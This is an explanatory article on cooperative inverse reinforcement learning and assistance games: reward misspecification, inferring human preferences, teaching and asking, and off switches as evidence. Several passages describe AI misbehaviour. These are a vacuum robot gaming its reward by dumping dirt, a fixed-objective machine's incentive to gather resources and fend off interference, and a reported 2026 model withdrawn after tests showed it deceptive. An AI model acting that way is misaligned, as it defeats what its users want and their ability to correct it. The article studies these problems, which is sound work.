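# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: AI systems that stay uncertain about what people want

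## Fixed objectives and learning what people want from what they do

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a proposal for building AI systems that serve people. The machine's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it doesn't know at first what they are. It has to learn them from what the person does and act sensibly in the meantime. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets this up as a game between a human and a machine in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The newer name for this is the assistance game. Much of its appeal is that the machine has a reason to ask questions and, under some conditions, to let people switch it off, whereas a machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to do either.

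### The standard model

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the 2016 proposal with three others, calls the design he wants to replace the "standard model". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes it as one in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner, for example, finds the lowest-cost path to a goal that someone has typed in. Other disciplines take the same approach. Control theorists minimise a cost, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise utility or profit.

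Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about this arrangement in 1960. He wrote that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The usual illustration is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family.

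A more everyday example, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues retell, comes from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. If designers reward a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt, the robot maximizes its reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

A Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time, makes this exact. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.) A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. In the robot's case, the floor is either dirty or clean, the robot can suck up dirt, dump it or wait, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever it picks up dirt. Later rewards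 count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans once and then waits collects 1 in total. A robot that alternates between sucking and dumping collects 1 now, 0.81 two steps later, 0.66 two steps after that and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Reward is the only measure of success in this model, so the robot that keeps dumping dirt counts as the more successful one.

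If the designers give a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor, cleaning once and waiting yields 10, while the dumping cycle still yields 5.3. If the suction is unreliable, the robot compares expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability, so an attempt that succeeds four times in five counts as 0.8 of a success.

The repair was easy because the world had two states and anyone could see the fault. Russell argues against the standard model on the grounds that such repairs do not stay easy. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his argument that nobody can list every goal, subgoal, exception and caveat in a reward function and weight each correctly, or even know what the right ones are. In a laboratory, the omissions do little harm because the robot can do little. They become dangerous when the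 machine is capable. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he describes the danger as a combination of misalignment and competence. A capable machine with a fixed objective also has an incentive to gather resources and fend off anyone who might interfere, because interference would lower its score.

His example of a system already in use is the software that selects posts on social media. It maximises clicks or something close to them, and he argues that it learns to change its users because people whose clicking is predictable are easier to serve. For support, he cites a 2019 opinion article that he co-wrote. The mechanism is plausible, but it would need better evidence to count as an established effect.

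Russell says he was among those who overlooked the problem. The first edition of his textbook, which he dates to 1994, already included the vacuum robot and organised the whole field around agents that maximise a performance measure. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview for Estonian public broadcasting, he says he did not notice at the time that no single measure can include everything that matters.

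### When the machine does not know the objective

In the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows for certain what state the world is in or what its actions will do. Most of them still assumed that it knows its objective for certain, which Russell finds hard to explain. In his example, a program that recommends medical treatments cannot know beforehand what the patient, the relatives, the doctors and the insurers each care about.

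Suppose the vacuum robot has two candidate reward functions. A woman is at home in the afternoon, and the robot does not know whether she cares most about a spotless floor or about quiet. In the literature, an unknown reward parameter, θ, encodes what the human wants. The robot can run its motor, or it can use a silent brush that picks up only the coarse dirt.

| | θ = spotless floor | θ = quiet | Average at 50:50 |
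|---|---|---|---|
| Run the motor | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Use the brush | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over θ, here one half for each possibility. The motor has an expected reward of 0.5 and the brush has an expected reward of 1, so the robot brushes. A robot that was certain the motor gives a reward of 0.5 and the brush gives 1 would also brush. If nothing the two robots observe gives them information about θ, the uncertainty makes no difference to their behavior over any longer sequence of choices either, because the expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards from each choice.

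Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this, extending an earlier result of Ramachandran and Amir. When the machine will receive no further evidence about θ, its best policy is the one that would be best if θ equaled the mean of its belief. In their example, θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much someone prefers paperclips to staples. A machine whose belief is spread evenly from 0 to 1/3 acts as though θ were 1/6.

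This holds only if no more evidence is coming. A robot that can ask the woman what she wants before it starts will run the motor if she wants a spotless floor and use the brush if she wants quiet, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The answer raises its expected reward by 1, so it should ask whenever asking reduces the reward by less than that. The robot with the averaged rewards would never give up any reward for an answer, since no answer could change what it does. Averaging the uncertainty away is therefore a mistake when the machine could still learn something. This is why Russell considers the main difference between his model and the standard one to be the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it runs.

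The formal tool for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, here θ. The machine holds a belief about θ and updates it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A policy in a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, and an action can be worth taking purely for the information it provides.

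### Inferring rewards from behaviour

A robot can learn what people want by watching what they do instead of asking them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning finds behaviour that suits a given reward function. The idea goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

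That set is too large to single out one answer. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, and doubling all the rewards in a function that fits gives another that fits equally well. Ng and Russell therefore needed an extra criterion, and preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. Some of their algorithms assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy. Others need only samples of behaviour, which *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, points out is more common when the data come from human experts.

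A further difficulty is that people make mistakes. If the machine assumes perfect choice, one slip by the woman can rule out the truth for good. The usual remedy is to model her as noisily rational: she picks better options more often than worse ones, and her errors are rarer the more they cost. In symbols, the probability that she chooses action a is

P(a | θ) = exp(λ · R(a; θ)) / Σ exp(λ · R(a′; θ))

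where R(a; θ) is the reward of the action, the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her, and λ sets how reliable she is. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and her behaviour carries no information about θ. As λ grows without limit she always picks the best option.

Suppose the woman cleaned the floor herself the day before, with the same two tools and the same rewards as in the table, and take λ = 1. If she wants quiet, the probability that she reaches for the brush is e¹/(e¹ + e⁻²), or 0.95. If she wants a spotless floor, it is e¹/(e¹ + e³), or 0.12. The robot starts with 50:50 odds and sees her take the brush. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants quiet is now 0.95/(0.95 + 0.12), or about 89%. A robot that sees one such choice before acting can expect a reward of 1.81, compared with 1 if it sees nothing and 2 if it gets an answer it can fully trust.

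These figures depend heavily on λ, a property of the woman that the robot's designers have to estimate or guess. If λ is 0.1, the same observation moves the belief from 50% to only 56%. Models of this family still became the common choice. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call one close relative the most popular formulation of IRL. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists difficulties that remain whichever rule is used, including computation that grows faster than the size of the problem.

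Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a possible solution to the problem of the wrong objective, in which a machine observes people, infers their reward function and optimises it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the machine should not adopt the inferred reward as its own. If a robot infers from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it should aim to get coffee for that person, not for itself. The second is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently and alone, whereas a person who wants help would stop to explain where the spare coffee is.

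### Russell's three principles

*AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, traces the idea to a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was on the Paris Metro on his way to a choir rehearsal. He explained it to general readers as three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

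In the vacuum example, the rewards in the table belong to the woman, and the robot has none of its own. Its belief starts at 50:50 and changes when she reaches for the brush. In the book, preferences cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and behaviour includes any choice between options. The initial belief must also give every logically possible preference some probability, even if tiny, because under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Russell intends the principles as guidance for developers, not as rules to be typed into a machine. The principles also keep the standard model as a special case, because if people ever did manage to write down an objective completely and correctly, the uncertainty would vanish and the machine could simply optimise that objective.

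Russell does not expect that to happen. In October 2026 he spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet, after OpenAI had scrapped a model it had meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown the model to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time", he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he said that he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. People take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with them and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run on its own. He wants governments to require certification before release, as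 they do for passenger aircraft.

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the Midas problem still has force, arguing that computers can now grasp human intent, which they could not do ten years ago. This is partly right, since a language model would probably not misread Midas's wish as the god did. But the objection covers only whether a model understands what people want, not whether it acts on it. A model can understand its instructions and still deceive the people who wrote them.

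Russell's recent remarks are slightly at odds with the 2016 paper that launched the approach. In it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered CIRL as a formal definition of the "value alignment problem" and closed with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". In his interview with ERR Novaator, Russell instead describes a framework in which the AI is never completely certain of its goal. The difference matters because, by the averaging result, a machine that has nothing left to learn about θ acts just like one with a fixed objective, even if the objective it has settled on is wrong.

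## The assistance game: definition and what sets it apart

The vacuum robot worked alone once it had some idea of what the woman wanted. In an assistance game, the person and the machine act side by side and share a reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) illustrates this with a human and a robot who cook together. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two portions of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one portion of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one portion of any ingredient or do nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the meal she wants and 0 otherwise. The robot does not know which meal she wants, and she cannot tell it. Malik and colleagues add this restriction to mimic the trouble people have in specifying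 what they want.

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a list, M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where the superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot.

| Item | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | how many portions of each ingredient are ready |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the machine | prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
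| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | the stock grows by whatever the two have just prepared |
| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ | sandwich, soup |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward, the same for both players | 1 when the meal she wants is ready, otherwise 0 |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | the probability of each combination of starting state and θ | an empty counter, with both meals equally likely |
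| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | a meal that comes later counts for less |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees what the other did, and both receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The world then moves to a new state according to T. In the original version the players act at the same time, but in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human moves first and the robot sees her move before it responds.

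The machine receives the reward but doesn't observe it, so its policy can depend only on past states and both players' past actions. If it could see past rewards, it could often work out θ from them. The human's policy has the same inputs plus θ. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over draws from P₀. The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, so the human teaches and the machine learns only when doing so leads to more of what the human wants.

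The definition makes several idealised assumptions, including that θ stays the same for the whole game, that the human knows θ from the start, and that both players share the prior P₀. In practice, people change their minds and often discover what they want by trying things, and nobody knows how to write down a prior over everything a person might care about. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) partly relaxes the first assumption by letting θ differ between rounds of a repeated game. The sequence of preferences must still be settled before play begins, so the assistant's actions cannot alter it.

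### Reducing two players to one

Finding a good pair of policies is usually much harder than finding a single good policy, because the best policy for each player depends on what the other will do. Such problems are generally modelled as decentralised POMDPs (Dec-POMDPs), in which several players share a reward but each sees only its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that with two or more players and a limited number of steps, this problem is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time. An ordinary POMDP, which has one player, is also hard (PSPACE-complete), but exact algorithms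 can solve it in exponential time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game can be reduced to the easier problem. They use a method from Nayyar and colleagues, in which an imaginary coordinator sees only what both players can see. Before each step, the coordinator gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action. The robot has no private information, so its rule is just an action, such as "prepare bread". The human privately knows θ, so her rule gives an action for each possible value, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator then sees what she prepares and updates its belief about θ, concluding that she wants soup if she prepares tomatoes.

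The coordinator is a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, so its problem is a POMDP. Each POMDP state pairs a world state with a value of θ, giving |S| × |Θ| states. If the counter has room for up to three portions of each ingredient, the kitchen has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 world states, and with two possible meals the POMDP has 128. By Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, for every pair of policies in the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same total reward. As a corollary, there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ. The machine therefore doesn't need to store who prepared what and when, as long as it has kept its belief up to date.

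In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track everything each player might have privately observed, and the number of possibilities grows with every step. If each player privately observes one yes-or-no signal per step, after twenty steps there are about a million possible histories for each player and about a trillion combinations. In the assistance game, the only private information is θ, and the set of its possible values doesn't grow. This saving disappears if the machine has private information too. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) lets both players make private observations, which makes the game as hard as any two-player Dec-POMDP.

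Even the reduced problem is large, because each of the coordinator's choices combines an action for the robot with a complete rule for the human. The number of choices is |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|. If the human and the robot have four actions each, there are 4² × 4 = 64 choices with two meals and about 4.2 million with ten. Malik and colleagues later removed the exponential factor, but according to Lazarski and Fisac, planning over beliefs is still too slow to use while a person is waiting.

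The coordinator is a mathematical device that implicitly relies on a strong assumption, that the two players agree on a complete plan before the human learns θ. The reduction gives the best they could do under that assumption. For example, under one plan the robot starts with bread, and the human starts with meat if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. Under another, the robot starts with meat, and the human starts with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. Both plans are optimal, since either meal is ready after two steps. But if the human follows the first plan and the robot follows the second, a sandwich begins with two portions of meat when it needs only one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players with a joint plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", and they leave open how two independent players would agree on one.

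One way around this is to have the machine commit to a policy first. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a game in which the machine chooses a policy at the start of each episode and the human responds to it. In the paper's example, a human walks through a maze towards a target that the machine does not know, while the machine decides which doors to unlock. Her route depends on which doors are open, so the machine can learn more about where she is heading by changing the layout. The two no longer need to agree on a plan beforehand, but the human has to understand the machine's whole policy before she moves, which is hard outside a small maze.

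### How it differs from similar models

A machine in an assistance game tries to get coffee for the person, whereas one that adopted the reward function it had inferred by IRL would try to get coffee for itself. Plain IRL also assumes that the person acts as though the machine were not there. Lazarski and Fisac give an example in which this assumption prevents the person from getting what she wants. She and a robot are building a shape out of blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. Shape B needs one more block at the side and one on top, in either order. A perfectly rational person working alone would therefore put the next block at the side with probability 1 if she wanted A and ½ if she wanted B.

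Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 25% in A, and she puts her block at the side. Its belief in A rises to (0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts a block on top and finishes B. If she had started with the top block, only B would have fitted. She therefore cannot get A with either first move, even though the robot's arithmetic is correct for a person working alone. If each player knows the other is there, she can keep the side position for A and start with the top for B, and a robot that expects this can tell which shape she wants from her first block.

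The assistance game most closely resembles the hidden-goal model that Fern, Natarajan and colleagues introduced in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). In that model, an assistant watches a person pursue a goal it cannot see and chooses actions to help her. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces assistance games back to this work as well as to the 2016 proposal. The main difference is that Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the assistant's environment, and her behaviour follows a fixed pattern that depends on her goal and the state of the world. In the kitchen, she would choose ingredients according to the recipe and what was already on the counter, and never to show the robot what she wanted.

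Treating the person as part of the environment makes the problem an ordinary POMDP, with no need for an imaginary coordinator. The problem is still hard, though. Fern and colleagues prove that choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain. The simpler model may also be more realistic for people who pay no attention to what their assistant knows. But it cannot explain why anyone would go out of their way to teach a machine, because it treats the person's pattern of behaviour as fixed rather than chosen.

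Economists have studied a similar relationship for longer. In a principal–agent model, an employer (the principal) designs pay and bonuses to get an employee (the agent) to act in the employer's interest. The employee knows things the employer does not and has other desires, such as an easier day. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a 1975 article by Kerr, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, which collects cases where such incentives produced the wrong behaviour. The information gap is reversed in the assistance game, where the person giving the orders knows something the machine does not. That gap is the only source of trouble, because if people could write down θ, they could program it into the machine, and the machine would have no reason to do anything else.

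This holds by definition, since the two players have identical payoffs. Whether engineers can build a machine that has this objective is a separate question. If training leaves a system with aims of its own, the principal–agent model describes the situation better, and the results about assistance games no longer apply.

### What counts as evidence about θ

The definition does not restrict the human's actions. She can work on the task herself, answer questions, push the robot's arm aside or switch it off. To learn from all of these, the robot needs to know how probable each action would be under each value of θ. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a single method, which treats whatever she does as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. The set is often implicit, meaning that nobody has listed the options for her. Since the reward function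 scores what the robot does, not what a person says or presses, the method also has to translate each option into robot behaviour.

| Evidence | What she chose from | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | all the ways of doing the task | this way is better than the others |
| Comparison | two behaviours put in front of her | the one she picked is better |
| Correction | all the pushes she could have given | the adjusted movement is better than the other possible adjustments |
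| Off switch | switching off or leaving the robot alone | stopping here is better than carrying on |
| Instruction | all the things she could have told the robot to do | behaviour that fits her words is better than behaviour that fits other instructions |
| State of the room | all the states she could have left it in | getting it into this state was worth the effort |

The last row doesn't require the person to act while the robot is present. If the shoes by the door are in a neat line, someone took the trouble to arrange them. Considering what she did not choose also helps the robot interpret instructions. If she says "Do not go into the water", a robot that stays still has literally obeyed, but she would probably have told it to stay still if she had wanted that.

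For example, the vacuum robot starts with even odds on whether the woman wants a spotless floor or quiet. It turns on its motor. She can leave it running, which is worth 3 to her if she wants a spotless floor and −2 if she wants quiet, or switch it off so that the robot stands still, which is worth 0 either way. She switches it off. With the reliability parameter λ at 1, the probability that she does this is e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻²), or 0.88, if she wants quiet, and e⁰/(e⁰ + e³), or 0.047, if she wants a spotless floor. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief that she wants quiet rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.047), or 95%.

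The robot can combine different kinds of evidence in the same calculation. Suppose it then offers her a choice between the motor and the silent brush, and she picks the brush. The brush is worth 1 to her whether she wants quiet or a spotless floor, but she picks it with probability 0.95 if she wants quiet and 0.12 if she wants a spotless floor. Multiplying these probabilities by the earlier figures brings the robot's belief in quiet to 99%. The multiplication is valid only if her two choices are independent given θ. If she switched off the motor and refused it a minute later for the same passing reason, such as a phone call, the robot has counted that reason twice.

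Jeon and colleagues point out that with any implicit set, the robot can also be wrong about what her options were. Suppose she could have told the robot to change to the brush instead of switching it off. That would have been worth 1 to her, so she is now less likely to switch it off in both cases, with probabilities of 0.26 and 0.042. The robot's belief in quiet should then be 86%, but a robot that overlooks the third option will be overconfident, with a belief of 95%. The mistake is small here because the sets differ by only one option, whereas for a demonstration the robot has to guess everything she might have done.

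A written objective can also be evidence of what its designer wants, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it that way. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She is thinking of lawns and dirt paths and does not think to penalise lava. A robot that takes her function literally will drive straight through any lava it meets.

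Their method rests on the assumption that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the environments they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(λ · V)

Here V is the expected true reward the robot would earn in the designer's environment if it followed the written reward, and λ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Alice's environment had no lava, so true rewards that differ only in how they treat lava give the same V and explain her choice equally well. The robot can learn from her written reward that she prefers dirt to grass, but its belief about lava doesn't change.

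A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still drive into lava. If it maximises expected reward and expects no further evidence, it acts on its average estimate. When it thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, the two possibilities cancel out and it drives on. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore make the robot cautious by having it sample reward functions from its belief and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. In their simulated grid worlds, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did worse when it relied on a classifier to identify the terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

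As the paper acknowledges, a cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. Planning for the worst case is an addition to the assistance game, whose players maximise expected reward. In the game, a robot that was unsure about lava would do better to ask Alice whenever she was available.

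## Why the human teaches and the machine asks

A robot that is unsure about lava has a reason to ask Alice, and Alice has as much reason to tell it before it asks, because they share a reward and the robot's ignorance can lower it. But the action that tells the robot most about θ may not be the one that achieves most on its own, so teaching can mean giving up some immediate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to work out when this is worthwhile.

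### Paperclips and staples

A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The human knows θ, but the robot starts out treating every value as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot sees what she made, then makes a much larger batch, and the game ends.

| Choice | Her two items | Their worth | The robot's batch | Its worth |
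|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staples | 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) |
| Some of each | 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 |
| Paperclips | 2 paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 90θ |

Suppose she ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth most by itself, which the paper calls demonstration by expert. She then makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three choices are worth 1.

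A robot that expects an expert demonstration and sees the human make two staples concludes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5. It will get no more evidence, so it should act on the mean of its belief, by the averaging result (Theorem 2 of the paper). With a mean of 0.25, the robot expects a reward of 67.5 from 90 staples, 50 from a mixed batch and 22.5 from 90 paperclips, so it makes the staples.

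That is a poor result for a human whose θ is 0.49. She prefers staples only slightly, so the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9 to her, less than the 50 she would get from the mixed batch. Her own two staples add 1.02, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot takes θ to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

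The same comparison shows for which values of θ she should do this. Making two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. These are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Making two paperclips leads to a total worth 92θ, which equals 51 when θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values of θ, she does better to make one of each.

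Once the robot knows that she plays this way, it has no reason to change its responses. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but the mean is still 0.5. If she makes two staples, it infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of 0.22, so it still makes staples. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair of policies as the optimal equilibrium of the game.

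The human does not teach every time it would help the robot. At θ = 0.445, a mixed batch from the robot is worth 50 and a batch of 90 staples is worth 49.95. Getting the robot to make the mixed batch would gain 0.05, but her own items would be worth 0.11 less. She therefore makes two staples, and the robot makes 90 staples, which is slightly worse than the mixed batch.

Theorem 3 generalizes the example. It concerns apprenticeship games, in which the human and the robot take turns during a learning phase and the robot then acts alone. In some of these games, when the robot expects expert demonstration, the human's best response is to do something else. IRL is the robot's best response to an expert, so a robot that uses IRL gives the human a reason not to demonstrate as an expert, even though IRL assumes the human will.

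The theorem is only that such games exist, so one example is enough to prove it. It doesn't establish how much teaching increases the reward. In the office-supplies game, the total reward averaged over all values of θ is 69 with an expert and about 69.27 with a teacher. It would be only 69.28 if the robot knew θ exactly. Teaching captures nearly all of the possible gain, but that gain is small because there is only an 11% chance that θ falls in the range where the human teaches. Within that range, the gain averages 2.5.

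Users who understand how a robot learns will probably not behave as its designers assumed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach the robot quickly, even if they earn less reward. A robot that mistakes such a demonstration for an expert's still makes the right batch in this game, but it becomes certain that θ is exactly 0.5 when it could be 0.45. That false certainty could do harm in a longer game.

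### Showing a robot around a map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved the office-supplies game by checking every possibility, which is impractical for larger problems. They proposed an approximation for those and tested it in 2016 in a simulated navigation task. The task uses a grid with several fixed points, each at the center of a smooth bump of reward or penalty. Both players know where the points are, but only the human knows θ, which lists the height of each bump, from −1 to 1. She steers the robot for the first half of the game, starting it in the middle of the map. The robot then starts from a random position and drives itself.

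An expert drives straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there. The robot learns where that square is and little else. In the paper's illustration, a teacher also visits a second area of high reward, and the robot infers a map much closer to the true one. The approximation finds such a path τ by maximising

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much of each bump the path τ takes in, and φ(θ) is the average φ(τ) that the robot would expect from someone with her true θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty, weighted by η, for paths that would mislead the robot. When η = 0, she maximizes only the reward, as the expert does.

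The experiment used 500 randomly drawn values of θ on maps with 3 points and with 10. The teacher's demonstrations beat the expert's on every measure, including the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. On the two measures of error in the inferred rewards, the advantage was larger with 3 points, which the paper presents as a sign that fewer quantities are easier to teach.

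The human in these runs was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the result shows how much a well-informed teacher can gain. Finding out whether people teach this way would require a study with human participants.

A follow-up experiment varied λ, which sets how reliably the robot expects the human to choose well. The teacher did best when λ was neither very low nor very high. At λ = 0, the robot learns nothing from her path. At a very high λ, it expects her to follow the single best path, and many different values of θ have the same best path. If two maps share their best square and differ only in the second best, she cannot show the robot which one is right. A robot that expects some imperfection expects her to spend some time near the second-best area if she likes it, so a visit there is informative.

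### What to ask, and when

An apprenticeship game separates learning from acting. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argue that this separation rules out much of what a helpful machine could do. They contrast assistance with reward learning, in which one part of the system estimates what people want and another part then optimises that estimate. In an assistance game, a single decision-maker does both, so its plans can account for what it expects to learn later.

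On the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Shah, then a research scientist at DeepMind, gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and out of reach. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask her which she wants and then add the filling.

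Suppose the right pie is worth 9 to her, a wrong one is worth 3, and each hour she waits after getting home subtracts 2. She'll be back in two hours. The crust takes an hour, and the filling and baking together take another. If the robot guesses and bakes at once, it is right one time in three, for an expected reward of 5. If it does nothing until it can ask, the pie is right but two hours late, which also gives 5. If it makes the crust first, the pie is right and one hour late, which gives 7.

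A system that must finish learning before it acts can't carry out the best plan, because that plan includes a question partway through the task. Shah and colleagues also show that assistance and reward learning are equivalent if all communication happens before any action.

Combining the two also changes which questions are worth asking. Suppose the office-supplies robot knows that θ is below 0.5 and may ask one more question before it makes its batch. Asking "Is θ below 0.25?" would cut the range in half, which is the most information about θ it can expect from a yes-or-no question. Yet the robot would make 90 staples after either answer, so the question is worth nothing. Asking "Is θ below 4/9?" gives it only about half as much information on average, because the answer is yes eight times out of nine. But after a no, the robot switches to 50 of each and gains 2.5 on average, so the question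 is worth 2.5/9, or about 0.28. A robot built to reduce its uncertainty about θ would ask the first question instead.

On TalkRL, Shah made the same point about a household robot that reasonably starts by asking when its owner likes to have dinner. It then asks what colour she would paint the house, and after that, where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. The answers all bear on her reward function. A person wouldn't ask about the aliens because they are unlikely to arrive, but to know that, the robot has to plan, predicting what will happen and what it will do. Designers could give a reward-learning system a list of likely situations, but they would then be doing part of the planning by hand and building it into the learning stage. A robot in an assistance game can wait to ask about the aliens until it sees signs of an invasion.

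The machine doesn't always need to ask. In another of Shah's cases, the robot is loading the dishwasher when it notices someone collecting ingredients for a pie, and it fetches the mixing bowl. A reward-learning system could watch her make the whole pie and help the next time, but this robot learns early enough to help with the current one, if it already knows a lot about kitchens and what people in them tend to want.

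The argument concerns how a finished system behaves, which Shah separates from how developers train it. Developers could use human feedback to train a system that asks and waits, like the pie-baking robot, or one that settles on an estimate of what people want and optimises for it.

### Reading actions as messages

When the human chooses her actions partly to inform the robot, the robot can learn more from them by taking this into account. Researchers call her behavior *pedagogic* and the robot's *pragmatic*. If she makes one of each item in the office-supplies game, a robot that takes her literally, as an expert who ignores it, infers that θ = 0.5. A pragmatic robot infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, which is what she means.

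Jaime Fernández Fisac and colleagues built a solution method around this in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). At every step of the game, the method searches for a pair of behaviours in which the human chooses actions based on how the robot will interpret them, and the robot takes into account how she chooses when it interprets them. They also replaced the perfectly rational human with a cognitive science model of how people teach and learn.

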